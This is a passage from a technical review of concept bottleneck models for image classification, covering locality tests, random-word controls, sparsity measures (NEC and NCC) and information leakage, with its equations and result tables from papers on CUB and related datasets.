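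Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, developed this idea into a set of measures. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. A model respects locality if changes outside this region leave the concept's score alone. For the masking test, they replace a region with a constant value and compute two averages over all concepts j:

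relevant masking = average of |ĉⱼ(region of j covered) − ĉⱼ(original)|

irrelevant masking = average of |ĉⱼ(region of m covered) − ĉⱼ(original)|

In the second line, m runs over the concepts whose regions don't overlap with j's. Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 for "red belly", and covering the belly lowers the score to 0.8, while covering the bill lowers it to 0.5. The change is 0.1 for the relevant region and 0.4 for the irrelevant one. The "red belly" score then depends more on the bill than on the belly, perhaps because the bill identifies the species.

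The other two measures don't cover any part of the image. Locality leakage measures the most a concept's score can change when the image is altered only outside the concept's region, however strange the result looks. Locality intervention measures the largest difference in score between an image and real images that have the same label for the concept.

Raman and colleagues conclude that many concept-based models in use fail to respect locality because they can't always distinguish one concept from another. This happened even in datasets without correlations for the model to exploit, so a CBM can use the wrong pixels without a bias in the data causing it.

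The three measures differ in how convincing they are as evidence about ordinary photographs. Neural networks are sensitive to changes designed to fool them, so a detector could fail the leakage test and still rely on the bill in ordinary photographs. The intervention measure counts any difference between images with the same label, including the difference between a clear and a blurred view of a bill. Because CUB assigns labels by species, the measure would even penalise a detector for giving a low score when the part is hidden. Masking is easier to interpret, but a blank patch on a bird is also unlike anything in the training images, which may itself change the score.

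A score can pass the masking test without detecting its concept. If a bill is distinctive enough to identify the species, a score for "curved bill" may depend only on pixels of the bill and still measure the species. Failing the test doesn't show that the features lack the concept, because the concept layer may have learned to use a correlate even though the features contained the concept. This is particularly likely if the training labels were the same for every photograph of a species.

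Kazmierczak and colleagues later found a way to examine locality in CLIP without covering anything. CLIP's image encoder builds its summary vector by adding up contributions from many layers, each of which has several attention heads, units that gather information from the patches. The CLIP score is a product with a fixed text vector, so it splits into a sum as well:

CLIP score = Σ A(i, l, h) + ε

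Here A(i, l, h) is the contribution that head h in layer l takes from patch i, and ε is the sum of the remaining terms, which they treat as small. Adding up each patch's contributions gives a map of the score. Their method, CHILI, then divides the contributions into those from the object the text names and those from its surroundings, since a high "tail" score can come from the tail or from the rest of the fox.

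Some patches store information about the whole image, so their positions on the map are meaningless. CHILI filters them out by removing patches whose values stand out from their neighbours. The remaining patches are not entirely local either, because by the later layers each patch vector contains information from other parts of the image. The contribution of the patch that contains the fox's tail may therefore depend partly on the fox's head.

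## Controls with random words and untrained concept layers

Papers on CBMs usually report class accuracy first. High accuracy does not necessarily show that a model detects its concepts, even though the model identifies a bird's species only from scores for concepts such as its bill and belly. To test this, researchers replace the concepts with words unrelated to the images, leave the rest of the method unchanged and measure accuracy again. If accuracy hardly falls, the original figure is not evidence that the model detects its concepts.

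### Random words in place of descriptions

Two groups published such controls in the summer of 2023. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined a way to improve CLIP's classification without training. GPT-3 writes several descriptions of each class, and CLIP compares the image with texts such as "A photo of a waffle, which has a round shape". The predicted class is the one with the highest average score. Across eight datasets, the descriptions raised average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.56%.

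Roth and colleagues then replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m", and accuracy was 58.57%. With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions gave higher accuracy than the random text, but only by 0.2 and 0.6 points. In another test, they gave every class in a dataset the same random selection of GPT-3's descriptions, so a waffle could be described as having a duck's webbed feet. Accuracy in that test was 58.16%.

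They attribute the result to averaging. Each wording shifts the text vector a little away from the best one for the class, and the shifts partly cancel when CLIP averages over many wordings. In a further test that supports this explanation, using only the best-matching description for each class lowered accuracy. It should have raised accuracy if CLIP were checking the descriptions against the image.

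These texts all contain the class name, which accounts for most of the accuracy, so the experiment doesn't test a CBM. Naming the general category, as in "A photo of a bird:" before the species, raised plain CLIP's average accuracy to 58.96%. Adding GPT-3's descriptions to the random strings and the category raised accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%, so the experiment doesn't show that descriptions are useless.

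Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested random words in a concept bottleneck, where a linear layer predicts the species in CUB using only CLIP's similarity scores between the image and each phrase. They compared GPT-3's phrases with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the classifier was as accurate using random phrases as using GPT-3's. Its accuracy with random phrases dropped slightly at 256 phrases and sharply at 64.

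A third list combined random colours with one noun, as in "red wings" and "yellow wings". These phrases did worse than random words in long lists but better in short ones. Variety therefore seems to help long lists, whatever the words mean, and relevance to birds seems to help short ones.

### Why a long list of random concepts works

Yan and colleagues suspect that the text vectors of random words are nearly perpendicular to one another. Projecting an image vector of 512 numbers onto 512 perpendicular directions loses no information, because the scores give the same vector in different coordinates.

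The directions don't even have to be perpendicular. Let z be a feature vector of n numbers, and let W be the weights of an ordinary linear classifier, with one row per class, so that its class totals are Wz (plus constants, left out here). A random concept layer A with K rows turns z into K concept scores, Az. If K is at least n and A has full rank, meaning that its rows cover all n directions of the feature space, then A has a pseudo-inverse A⁺ for which A⁺A is the identity matrix. Now choose WA⁺ as the final layer of the CBM. Its class totals are

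(WA⁺)(Az) = W(A⁺A)z = Wz

which are exactly those of the ordinary classifier, for every image.

A case with two features shows what this does to an explanation. Suppose the classifier's total for some species is 3z₁ + z₂, and a random layer produces two scores that someone has named "pizza" and "lamp":

"pizza" = z₁ + z₂

"lamp" = z₁ − z₂

Then 2 · "pizza" + 1 · "lamp" = 3z₁ + z₂. The CBM makes the same decisions as the original classifier, and its explanations use the concepts "pizza" and "lamp".

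The version of CLIP that Yan and colleagues used represents each image with n = 512 features. A layer of 512 random rows has full rank with probability 1, so a final layer of 200 × 512 weights, with one row for each of the 200 species in CUB, can reproduce any linear classifier on CLIP's features. Training on class labels can find equally good weights without computing the pseudo-inverse, if no penalty prevents it. This is why 512 random words did as well as 512 phrases from GPT-3.

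The "wings" phrases did worse because their text vectors are very similar. Even if these vectors span the embedding space, the useful information lies in tiny differences between the scores. Recovering it takes very large weights, which ordinary training may never reach.

Published models often have enough concepts for the argument to apply. LaBo, for example, uses 10,000 phrases for CUB, far more than the number of features in a CLIP vector. LaBo allows only positive weights, but this hardly restricts the model, because adding the same number to a concept's weight for every class leaves the decision unchanged.

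### Fewer concepts than features

With fewer than n random concepts, some information is lost. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how much. Take one class total of the ordinary classifier, f(z) = w·z + b, fill A with independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and fit the best possible final layer to the scores. Averaged over images and over random layers, the squared error E(K) in the class total satisfies

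E(K) ≤ λ · (1 − K/n) · ‖w‖² if K < n

E(K) = 0 if K ≥ n

where λ is the largest variance that the features have in any direction.

The K rows of A span a random K-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional feature space, and the final layer can reconstruct only the part of w that lies in this subspace. All directions are equally likely, so by symmetry this part has, on average, a fraction K/n of the squared length of w. Multiplying the remaining squared length by λ gives the largest squared error that the missing part could cause.

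For n = 512, the factor 1 − K/n is 0.5 with 256 random concepts and 0.875 with 64. This fits the pattern that Yan and colleagues found, although the theorem gives an upper limit on the error in the totals and doesn't directly predict accuracy. A classifier can still be correct despite a large error, as long as the right class has the largest total. Real features also tend to vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual error is often well below the limit. De Santis and colleagues report that a final layer without sparsity can keep the original accuracy once K reaches about n/2. The theorem applies to random numbers, whereas the text vectors of random words share a common offset, so it describes the experiment with words only approximately.

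### Limiting the number of concepts

The solution WA⁺ generally gives every concept a non-zero weight for every class. If the final layer can use only a few concepts per class, it can no longer combine hundreds of arbitrary scores into the right total. Five random directions chosen in advance capture on average 5/512, about 1%, of the squared length of w. Picking the best five of 512 raises this to about 8%, by a rough calculation. A concept that separates the class from others can contribute much more with a single weight, so a sparse final layer should hurt random concepts more than useful ones.

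Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed comparing CBMs at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. For C classes,

NEC = (1/C) · Σ_y Σⱼ 1{w(y,j) ≠ 0}

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To reach a target such as NEC = 5, they train the final layer with penalties of different strengths, take the version closest to the target and delete its smallest weights until the number is exact.

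The next table gives class accuracy in percent at NEC = 5. The untrained layer has 512 to 4,096 random rows, depending on the dataset. The label-free CBM copies CLIP's scores for GPT-3's phrases, while VLG-CBM learns from an object detector's labels.

| Features | Dataset | Untrained layer | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
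| CLIP | ImageNet | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| CLIP | CUB | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| Network trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| Network trained on CUB | CUB | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

In the first five rows, the untrained layer is clearly the worst, as expected. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that accuracy at NEC = 5 reflects useful meaning in the concept layer. The last row doesn't fit this conclusion, because the untrained layer beats the label-free CBM by 15 points and comes within 8 points of the original network's 76.70%. The likely reason is that the network had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so its features separate them widely and even a crude approximation of W classifies most birds correctly. The comparison also somewhat favours the untrained layer, which has 512 varied scores to choose from, while the label-free CBM has only about 210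 concepts, many of them similar phrases about birds. Even so, a model can reach 69% accuracy on CUB with five scores per class without using any concepts.

Limiting NEC makes explanations more complete. Users usually see only the few concepts with the largest contributions, and in a model trained without a limit, these may not be enough to produce the decision. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by keeping only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's, but only 0.12% of the predictions of a VLG-CBM trained at NEC = 5.

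NEC counts weights regardless of their size or the concept scores, so a weight of 0.001 counts as much as a weight of 5. De Santis and colleagues point out that it also restricts the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, NEC = 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. A class such as "pineapple" may need more, because some photographs show the fruit peeled and others growing in a field.

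They propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead, which counts how many concepts a single decision needs. For one image and one class y, let uⱼ = |w(y,j)·ĉⱼ| be the size of concept j's contribution. Then

m(τ) = the smallest m for which the m largest uⱼ add up to at least τ · Σⱼ uⱼ

and NCC is the average of m(τ) over all images and classes. In the worked example of the two bird species, the contributions to A have sizes 0.90, 0.40 and 0.40, and those to B have sizes 0.80, 0.45 and 0.20. With τ = 0.8, the two largest cover 76% of the total for A, so A needs all three. For B the two largest cover 86%, so two are enough, and the average for this image is 2.5. NEC for the same model is 3. With τ = 1 the two measures agree, unless a concept score happens to be exactly zero.

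De Santis and colleagues use τ = 0.95, which leaves up to 5% of the contributions uncounted. Those contributions can determine which of two similar species the model predicts when their scores are close. A model with a low NCC can also have many non-zero weights. Their CUB model at NCC = 5 has non-zero weights for 271 of its 278 concepts, compared with 253 at NEC = 5.

Neither NEC nor NCC measures whether a concept score detects the concept it is named after. A model can classify an image from a single concept score, giving an NEC and an NCC of 1, even if that score detects the species instead.

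### When the concept labels contain the class

De Santis and colleagues found such a case in VLG-CBM, whose detector looks for each concept only in photographs of its assigned classes. They replaced all the concept names for CUB with random ones such as "bird pizza", including the word "bird" so that the detector would sometimes return a detection. The model did as well with these names as with descriptions of plumage, and came close to the original network's accuracy of 76.67% at an NCC of only about 1.5.

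The labels cause this result. Spare capacity can't explain it, because a decision based on one or two scores leaves almost none. Suppose the cardinal is the only class with the concept "bird pizza". The detector looks for it only in photographs of cardinals and marks it present in most of them, while every other photograph is automatically labelled "absent". A concept layer trained on these labels learns to recognise cardinals. The concept "red crest" would produce much the same concept layer, so the model's accuracy is little evidence that it can detect a crest.

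They then had the detector look for every concept in every image. Accuracy dropped substantially for both lists, and the real concepts did slightly better than the random ones when the model used few of them. VLG-CBM's accuracy at NCC = 5 was now 69.12%, almost the same as the 68.91% that Srivastava and colleagues measured for an untrained layer at NEC = 5. The two figures come from different papers with slightly different limits, but both were measured with a small network trained on CUB, so the named concepts seem to have added little to accuracy.

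De Santis and colleagues ran the same control on their own model, which takes its concepts from the network's features and has GPT-4.1 name and label them. For the random names, they withheld the example photographs GPT-4.1 normally sees, because those would have revealed the original concept. At an NCC of 3 to 5, both models were more accurate with real concepts than with random words. This advantage disappeared at an NCC of about 10 and above. They acknowledge that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage, because models with random words remain far more accurate than chance.

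### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

In their audit, Saralajew and colleagues look for the source of the extra accuracy in CBMs trained on human labels. A popular variant, the concept embedding model (CEM), represents each concept by a vector as well as a score and predicts the class from the vectors. In CEMs, part of the extra accuracy doesn't pass through the scores. They trained a linear probe to name the species from the scores alone. It reached 69.7% with species-level concept labels, compared with 76.9% for the CEM itself, and 52.2% with the original per-image labels, compared with 67.5%. A probe on the vectors nearly matched or slightly exceeded the CEM in both cases, so the missing information was in the vectors, where a user who reads the scores can't see it.

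An ordinary CBM predicts the species from the concept scores alone, but those scores can contain information about the species that is unrelated to the concepts they are named after. To find out how this information gets into the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that differ in how much of the photograph each feature can depend on. They used BagNets, in which each feature depends only on a small square patch, and for comparison a ResNet-50, whose features can depend on most or all of the image. Each model learned to predict the 112 species-level attributes. A linear probe then predicted the species from the trained model's concept scores.

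| What each feature depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels, trained jointly on species | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Restricting the features to patches of 33 pixels lowers concept accuracy by 5 points and species accuracy by 29. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet's scores comes from outside a local patch. Joint training raises species accuracy by 12 points but lowers concept accuracy by 20.

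The patches probably don't account for the whole drop. Saralajew and colleagues note that changing the network may affect more than the area each feature depends on, and that some attributes, such as shape, need a wider view than a small patch allows.

They also compare the 42.8% with the 37.5% that classifiers reached from the per-image human labels, and infer that the restricted model's scores carry about as much information as the attributes themselves. The match is loose, because the same model trained on per-image labels reached only 25.2%. The 37.5% also depends on the attribute list. When Yan and colleagues used all 312 of CUB's attributes instead of 112, a linear classifier on the human labels reached 47.4%.

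The length of the feature vector can also carry information about species. A standard concept score is the dot product of the feature vector and the concept's weight vector, which equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle reflects how well the image matches the concept. In a standard CBM that Saralajew and colleagues examined, the lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variance in the scores. Fixing both lengths at 1 lowered concept accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. This model was much less accurate than most published CBMs, so the 99.7% figure may not apply to them.

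Each score can also be traced to the small patch that produced it. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often this patch lay within about 34 pixels of the correct part of the bird.

| Concepts about the | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species-level labels, the model mostly uses the bird's head to predict labels for the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good guide to the species and the species determines every label. Per-image labels reduce this reliance on the head, though tails and legs remain hard to locate. Small patches therefore limit how much of the image a score can depend on, but the labels determine which patch is used.

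For the CEM, which doesn't work with patches, they blurred the part that a concept describes and measured the change in the concept's score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.017 when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user would find almost nothing in the concept scores to explain why.

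### Spare capacity and the meaning of real concepts

The random-word controls reveal spare capacity in the concept layer, but they don't show that real concepts are meaningless. Any concept layer of full rank passes on everything in the features, so a full-rank layer of 512 perfect detectors for bills, bellies and wings would be exactly as accurate as a random one. When the concept list is long, accuracy is therefore not evidence for or against the real concepts.

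Yan and colleagues responded to their finding by looking for short lists, which have little spare capacity. Their method first learns a small number of free vectors that classify the images well, with a penalty that keeps them close to typical text vectors, and then replaces each one with the nearest phrase from GPT-3. With only 32 phrases, they reached 60.27% accuracy on CUB. A random layer of 32 rows would preserve about 6% of the squared length of w, so the choice of phrases matters.

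The search favors phrases whose vectors separate species, regardless of why they do. Thirty-two phrases also outperform the human labels for all 312 attributes. Graded scores and better-chosen phrases may explain some of that lead, but the lead would also arise if the scores responded to the species as a whole.

The same doubt applies wherever real concepts beat random ones. On ImageNet, the label-free CBM with CLIP features beats the untrained layer by 35 points at NEC = 5, so the concept phrases make a large difference. But GPT-3 wrote those phrases about particular classes, so some of the 35 points may come from the association between phrase and class rather than from detecting the concept. For example, a "tail" score could respond to foxes even when the tail is out of view.

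The reply about spare capacity does not work for models whose labels depend on the class. With VLG-CBM's original labels, one or two scores were enough to identify the species, so each score must have been close to a species detector, whether its name was "bird pizza" or a description of the plumage. The reply also does not explain why the BagNet models predict wing concepts from the head.

Saralajew and colleagues accept that some extra information in the concept scores can be harmless when the concept list lacks something the task needs, but they ask researchers to find its source before crediting the accuracy to the concepts. On CUB, a model whose scores perfectly matched the human labels for every image would identify roughly 40% to 50% of the species. An untrained concept layer on a network trained on birds identifies more, so choosing between the two by accuracy would favor the model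 without concepts.

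## Leakage theory and intervention tests

On CUB, concept scores often carry more information about the species than the named concepts can account for. A score can carry this extra information and still be accurate, because concept accuracy depends only on whether the score falls on the right side of a threshold.

For example, a model might have to distinguish two equally common species, A and B, that both have a red belly. It gives "red belly" a score of 0.9 for every photograph of A and 0.8 for every photograph of B. Both scores count as "present", so concept accuracy is 100%. The true label is "present" for both species, so a classifier that used only this label would be right half the time. A classifier that uses the score can be right every time by choosing A above 0.85 and B below it.

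The definition in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) puts a number on this difference:

leakage = I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Here Y is the class, C the true label, Ĉ the score, and H the uncertainty that remains about the class. In the example, the label leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species and the score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead measures leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy that the true labels allow, which is 50 points here. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes this task leakage from inter-concept leakage, in which the score for one concept reveals another, as when the score for "red belly" also indicates bill shape.

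Like the LEAK score, these measures count harmless detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out. If the belly of species A really is a brighter red, the gap between 0.9 and 0.8 reflects that difference, and few users would object. But if the model has recognised A by its wings, the gap has nothing to do with bellies. Debole and colleagues give the example of a gender classifier whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team.

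Joint training rewards such scores. With a single concept that is present in every image, the concept loss is 0.105 for a score of 0.9 and 0.223 for a score of 0.8, so lowering the score for species B from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the average concept loss by 0.059. The final layer can then separate the species. If its weights for the two species differ by 44, it gives the right species a probability of 90%, and the label loss falls from 0.693 to 0.105. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss unless λ, the weight of the concept loss, is above about 10.

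A true correction can make the same model's prediction wrong. If a user sees the red belly in a photograph of B and raises the red-belly score from 0.8 to 1.0, the score passes 0.85 and the prediction changes from B, the correct class, to A.

### Early results and yes-or-no concepts

Researchers first reported leakage in jointly trained models, where the label loss acts on the scores directly. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues then found it in sequentially trained models in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). In sequential training the class labels never affect the scores, but the final layer can still learn to use any information the scores contain. Leakage can produce high class accuracy even when the concepts are uninformative about the class. It also occurs with empty concepts,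 because the score for a concept labelled "absent" in every image can still vary, for example between 0.01 and 0.03, and that variation can carry information.

One remedy is to turn each score into a yes or no, called a hard concept, before it reaches the final layer. In the red belly example, 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, so the classifier has to guess again. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* recommends combining hard concepts with independent training. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this lowers performance, because the two parts of the model can't adapt to each other during training.

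Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the hard concepts and, to recover accuracy, added a side channel and a sequential concept layer. The side channel is a separate set of unnamed binary units that can hold information missing from the concept list. The concept layer predicts concepts one after another, using its earlier predictions, so that predicting "red belly" makes "rufous belly" less likely. When a user corrects one concept, the model updates the others by sampling.

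*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that a side channel raises accuracy but reduces interpretability and the user's ability to correct the model. It adds that hard concepts can leak too, through concepts irrelevant to the task. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible patterns, so eight detectors whose mistakes depend on the species could in principle identify all 200 species in CUB.

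### A bottleneck that training does not enforce

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit of the concept layer to predict its concept, but it doesn't require the unit to exclude other information. A unit could even encode the whole image and still satisfy the concept loss, as long as the concept can be recovered from the unit.

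Their alternative, the minimal CBM (MCBM), adds the missing requirement. If zⱼ is the unit for concept j and x the image, then I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) should be zero, which means that the unit says nothing about the image beyond whether the concept is present. For each training image, the MCBM maximises

log q(y | z) + β · Σⱼ log q(cⱼ | zⱼ) − γ · Σⱼ KL( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

The first term rewards predicting the class, and the second rewards predicting the concepts. The third uses KL, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to penalise a unit whose distribution given the image differs from the one predicted from the concept label alone.

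Almudévar and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each unit and set a target of 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". The penalty, a KL term, then equals half the squared distance between the unit's value before noise and its target. Suppose the "red belly" unit contains the log-odds of the concept, which are 2.20 for species A (a score of 0.9) and 1.39 for species B (a score of 0.8). The penalties are 0.32 for A and 1.30 for B. Training pushes both values towards 3, and the gap between the species closes if the features show the belly clearly. The noise also hides much of the initial gap of 0.81, which is smaller than the noise's standard deviation.

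Almudévar and colleagues tested this on five datasets with deliberately incomplete concept lists. To measure leakage, they trained one classifier to predict an omitted attribute from the concept labels and another to predict it from both the labels and the units. The leakage column shows the share of uncertainty about the omitted attributes that the units removed. MPI3D contains pictures of objects on a robot arm. The MCBM figures are for the largest γ. All values are percentages.

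| Dataset | Leakage: CBM, MCBM | Concept accuracy: CBM, MCBM | Class accuracy: CBM, hard concepts in sequence, MCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1, 0.0 | 100, 100 | 99.9, 24.2, 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1, 0.0 | 100, 100 | 100.0, 29.7, 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5, 17.6 | 84.8, 84.8 | 73.8, 68.9, 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8, 2.4 | 96.3, 95.8 | 77.6, 75.5, 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4, 0.7 | 98.1, 97.6 | 91.1, 89.9, 88.7 |

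Shapes3D gives the clearest demonstration of leakage. The class is the object's shape, one of four, and the concept list leaves out the shape and the colours of the floor and walls. With hard concepts, the model was right 29.7% of the time, close to guessing. The ordinary CBM was right every time, with 100% concept accuracy, so about 70 points of its class accuracy came from leakage. Its concept units also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the orientation, which is of no use for the task, so a concept score can retain information that training doesn't reward.

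The leakage measure can miss the most important information. With the smallest γ, the MCBM had only 2.5% leakage on Shapes3D but still recognised the shape in every picture. The measure covers the omitted colours but not the shape, so a low value doesn't show that the units contain only their concepts.

On the more realistic datasets, removing leakage lowered class accuracy by two to four points. Almudévar and colleagues don't count this as a loss, since the model relies less on information that its concepts don't describe. On CIFAR-10, though, accuracy dropped three points while leakage hardly fell. The concept list for CIFAR-10 came from GPT-3, as do the lists for many CLIP-based models.

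### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the goal of removing leakage. A CBM without leakage can be accurate only if its concept list is complete, meaning that the image adds almost no information about the class once the concepts are known (I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0). Real lists are rarely complete. If a list of animal traits lacks "scales", for example, no detector for the other traits can make up for it when the model has to recognise reptiles. Developers who care about accuracy therefore have to allow some leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga proposes controlling instead of eliminating.

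Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation consists of a part C̄ᵢ that a user's correction replaces and a remainder Rᵢ that it leaves unchanged, and R is all the remainders together.

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means all concepts except i. Sufficiency means that the remainders contain everything about the class that the concept labels lack. Localisation means that the part a user can correct is as informative about the class as the concept itself. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an endpoint loss, which is the label loss when every concept score is replaced with the true concept label. As the weight of this loss grows, training approaches independent training, except that the final layer also receives the remainders.

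The main experiment used only 7 of CUB's 28 attribute groups, or 22 concepts. A hybrid model had 22 units aligned with these concepts and 500 others that could encode anything. The baseline was an independently trained CBM with only the 22 concepts.

| Measure | Hybrid with endpoint loss | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid also gained more from corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga found that the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights for each species, compared with 4.45 for two independent CBMs that differed only in their random starting values. Without the endpoint loss, the hybrid shared only 2.01. The leaky model looks as interpretable as the other on all these measures, so Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that most claims about leakage harming interpretability don't define interpretability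 and are unfalsifiable.

The argument from incomplete lists is sound, because no final layer can extract information that the concepts don't contain. Consistent with this, Almudévar and colleagues suggest adding an extra unit to hold task-relevant information outside the list, so that the named units can represent only their concepts. Havasi and colleagues built their side channel for the same purpose. The hybrid also holds much of the extra information in its free units, which a user can see have no names. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the more worrying case, in which the information is inside a score called "red belly".

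The evidence that the hybrid remains interpretable is weaker. Comparing only the five largest weights can miss the combined effect of 500 small ones. Suppose that five concepts each have a weight of 1 for some species and each free unit has a weight of 0.1. If all units vary equally and independently, the free units together add as much variance to the species total as the five concepts do, because 500 × 0.1² = 5 × 1², yet none of them would appear among the top five. The similar AUC values don't establish interpretability either, because CUB's shared labels let a detector score well by recognising the species.

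Some forms of the claim of harm can also be tested. To test whether the named concepts determine the prediction, a researcher can replace the free units with their average values and count how many predictions change. Kalampalikis and colleagues have proposed a measure of how far predictions depend on a side channel, and they penalise that dependence in training. The accuracies above already set a kind of lower limit, since the hybrid must be right on at least 25.7% of the photographs where the independent model is wrong. Its predictions for those photographs must depend partly on something other than the 22 concepts, whether it passes through the free units or leaks through the named scores.

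### Leakage when a concept is hard to detect

Leakage can come from an incomplete concept list, but it also arises when the features don't encode a listed concept. A concept layer trained on labels minimizes its loss by giving each image the probability p(z) that an image with feature vector z shows the concept. If the features encode the concept clearly, p(z) is near 0 or 1 and can carry little other information. If they don't, p(z) depends on whatever the features do encode.

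Suppose again that the concept is "red belly", and that the belly is red and in view in 90% of the photographs of species A and 80% of those of species B. Suppose also that the features identify the species but contain no other information about whether a red belly is in view in a particular photograph. The score with the lowest concept loss is then 0.9 for every photograph of A and 0.8 for every photograph of B. These are the same scores as in the opening example, but producing them did not require class labels. A final layer trained on these scores can identify the species perfectly, although the concept layer does not detect the belly.

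A model can therefore have high class accuracy even if it completely fails to detect a listed concept, as long as the features encode something correlated with that concept. Without such a correlate, the concept's score would be 0.85 for every image, and the final layer would lose whatever the concept could have contributed. Random-word controls show that a long list can hide this loss too, because other scores may supply the same information.

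This may explain why the MCBM removed so little leakage on CIFAR-10. Its penalty can push a unit to 3 or −3 only when the network can predict which of the two is correct. Otherwise, the value that minimises the squared penalty is 3 · (2p(z) − 1), which is 2.4 for species A and 1.8 for species B. The gap between the species narrows but does not close, however large γ is. Leakage should therefore persist where detection is poor, and the results on the five datasets are consistent with this. With the strongest penalty, leakage was zero where concept accuracy was 100%, at most 2.4% where it was 96% to 98%, and 17.6% where it was 85%. The datasets differ in other ways, so this pattern supports but does not prove the explanation.

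Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, examined the connection directly. Their models take a picture and a text, pass both through CLIP's encoders and predict concepts from the two vectors together. The first test used news articles with photographs, 195 concepts and four classes. For each concept, they measured

task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

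which is the extra information about the class as a share of the uncertainty about it. In jointly trained models, poorly detected concepts leaked significantly more than the rest, and concepts with more task leakage also had more inter-concept leakage.

To reduce both problems, Moreau and colleagues built f-CBM, which adds a squared version of this leakage measure to the training loss and replaces each weight in the final layer with a learned curve. With a curve, a higher concept score can favor a class up to a point and then have no further effect. A linear layer can't express this, so the concept scores in a linear model may become distorted to compensate.

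The table compares four models using the larger of two CLIP versions. Detection error is the root mean square difference from the reference scores. CT-CBM selects concepts that are easy to detect and uses a side channel only during training. The bird task has 15 species.

| Model | News: accuracy, detection error, task leakage | Birds: accuracy, detection error, task leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 97.9%, 0.044, 0.025 | 72.3%, 0.081, 0.025 |
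| Label-free CBM | 98.3%, 1.723, 0.271 | 76.7%, 1.528, 0.086 |
| CT-CBM | 98.5%, 0.125, 0.281 | 77.8%, 0.201, 0.065 |
| f-CBM | 98.2%, 0.057, 0.004 | 85.3%, 0.273, 0.045 |

Independent training gave the best detection on both tasks and the lowest class accuracy. On the news task, f-CBM had a sixth of the independent model's leakage and slightly worse detection. On the bird task, f-CBM was 13 points more accurate than the independent model, but its detection error was more than three times as high and it leaked more. The higher leakage contradicts Moreau and colleagues' claim that f-CBM leaks least on every dataset and with both versions of CLIP.

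Low leakage and good detection therefore often go together, but they can conflict. When Moreau and colleagues added the leakage loss and the curves to the independent model, leakage fell by 74% on the news task and by 46% on a text-only task. Detection improved on one of these tasks and worsened on the other, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which. In f-CBM itself, adding the leakage loss cut leakage on the news task by 73% and left detection about the same.

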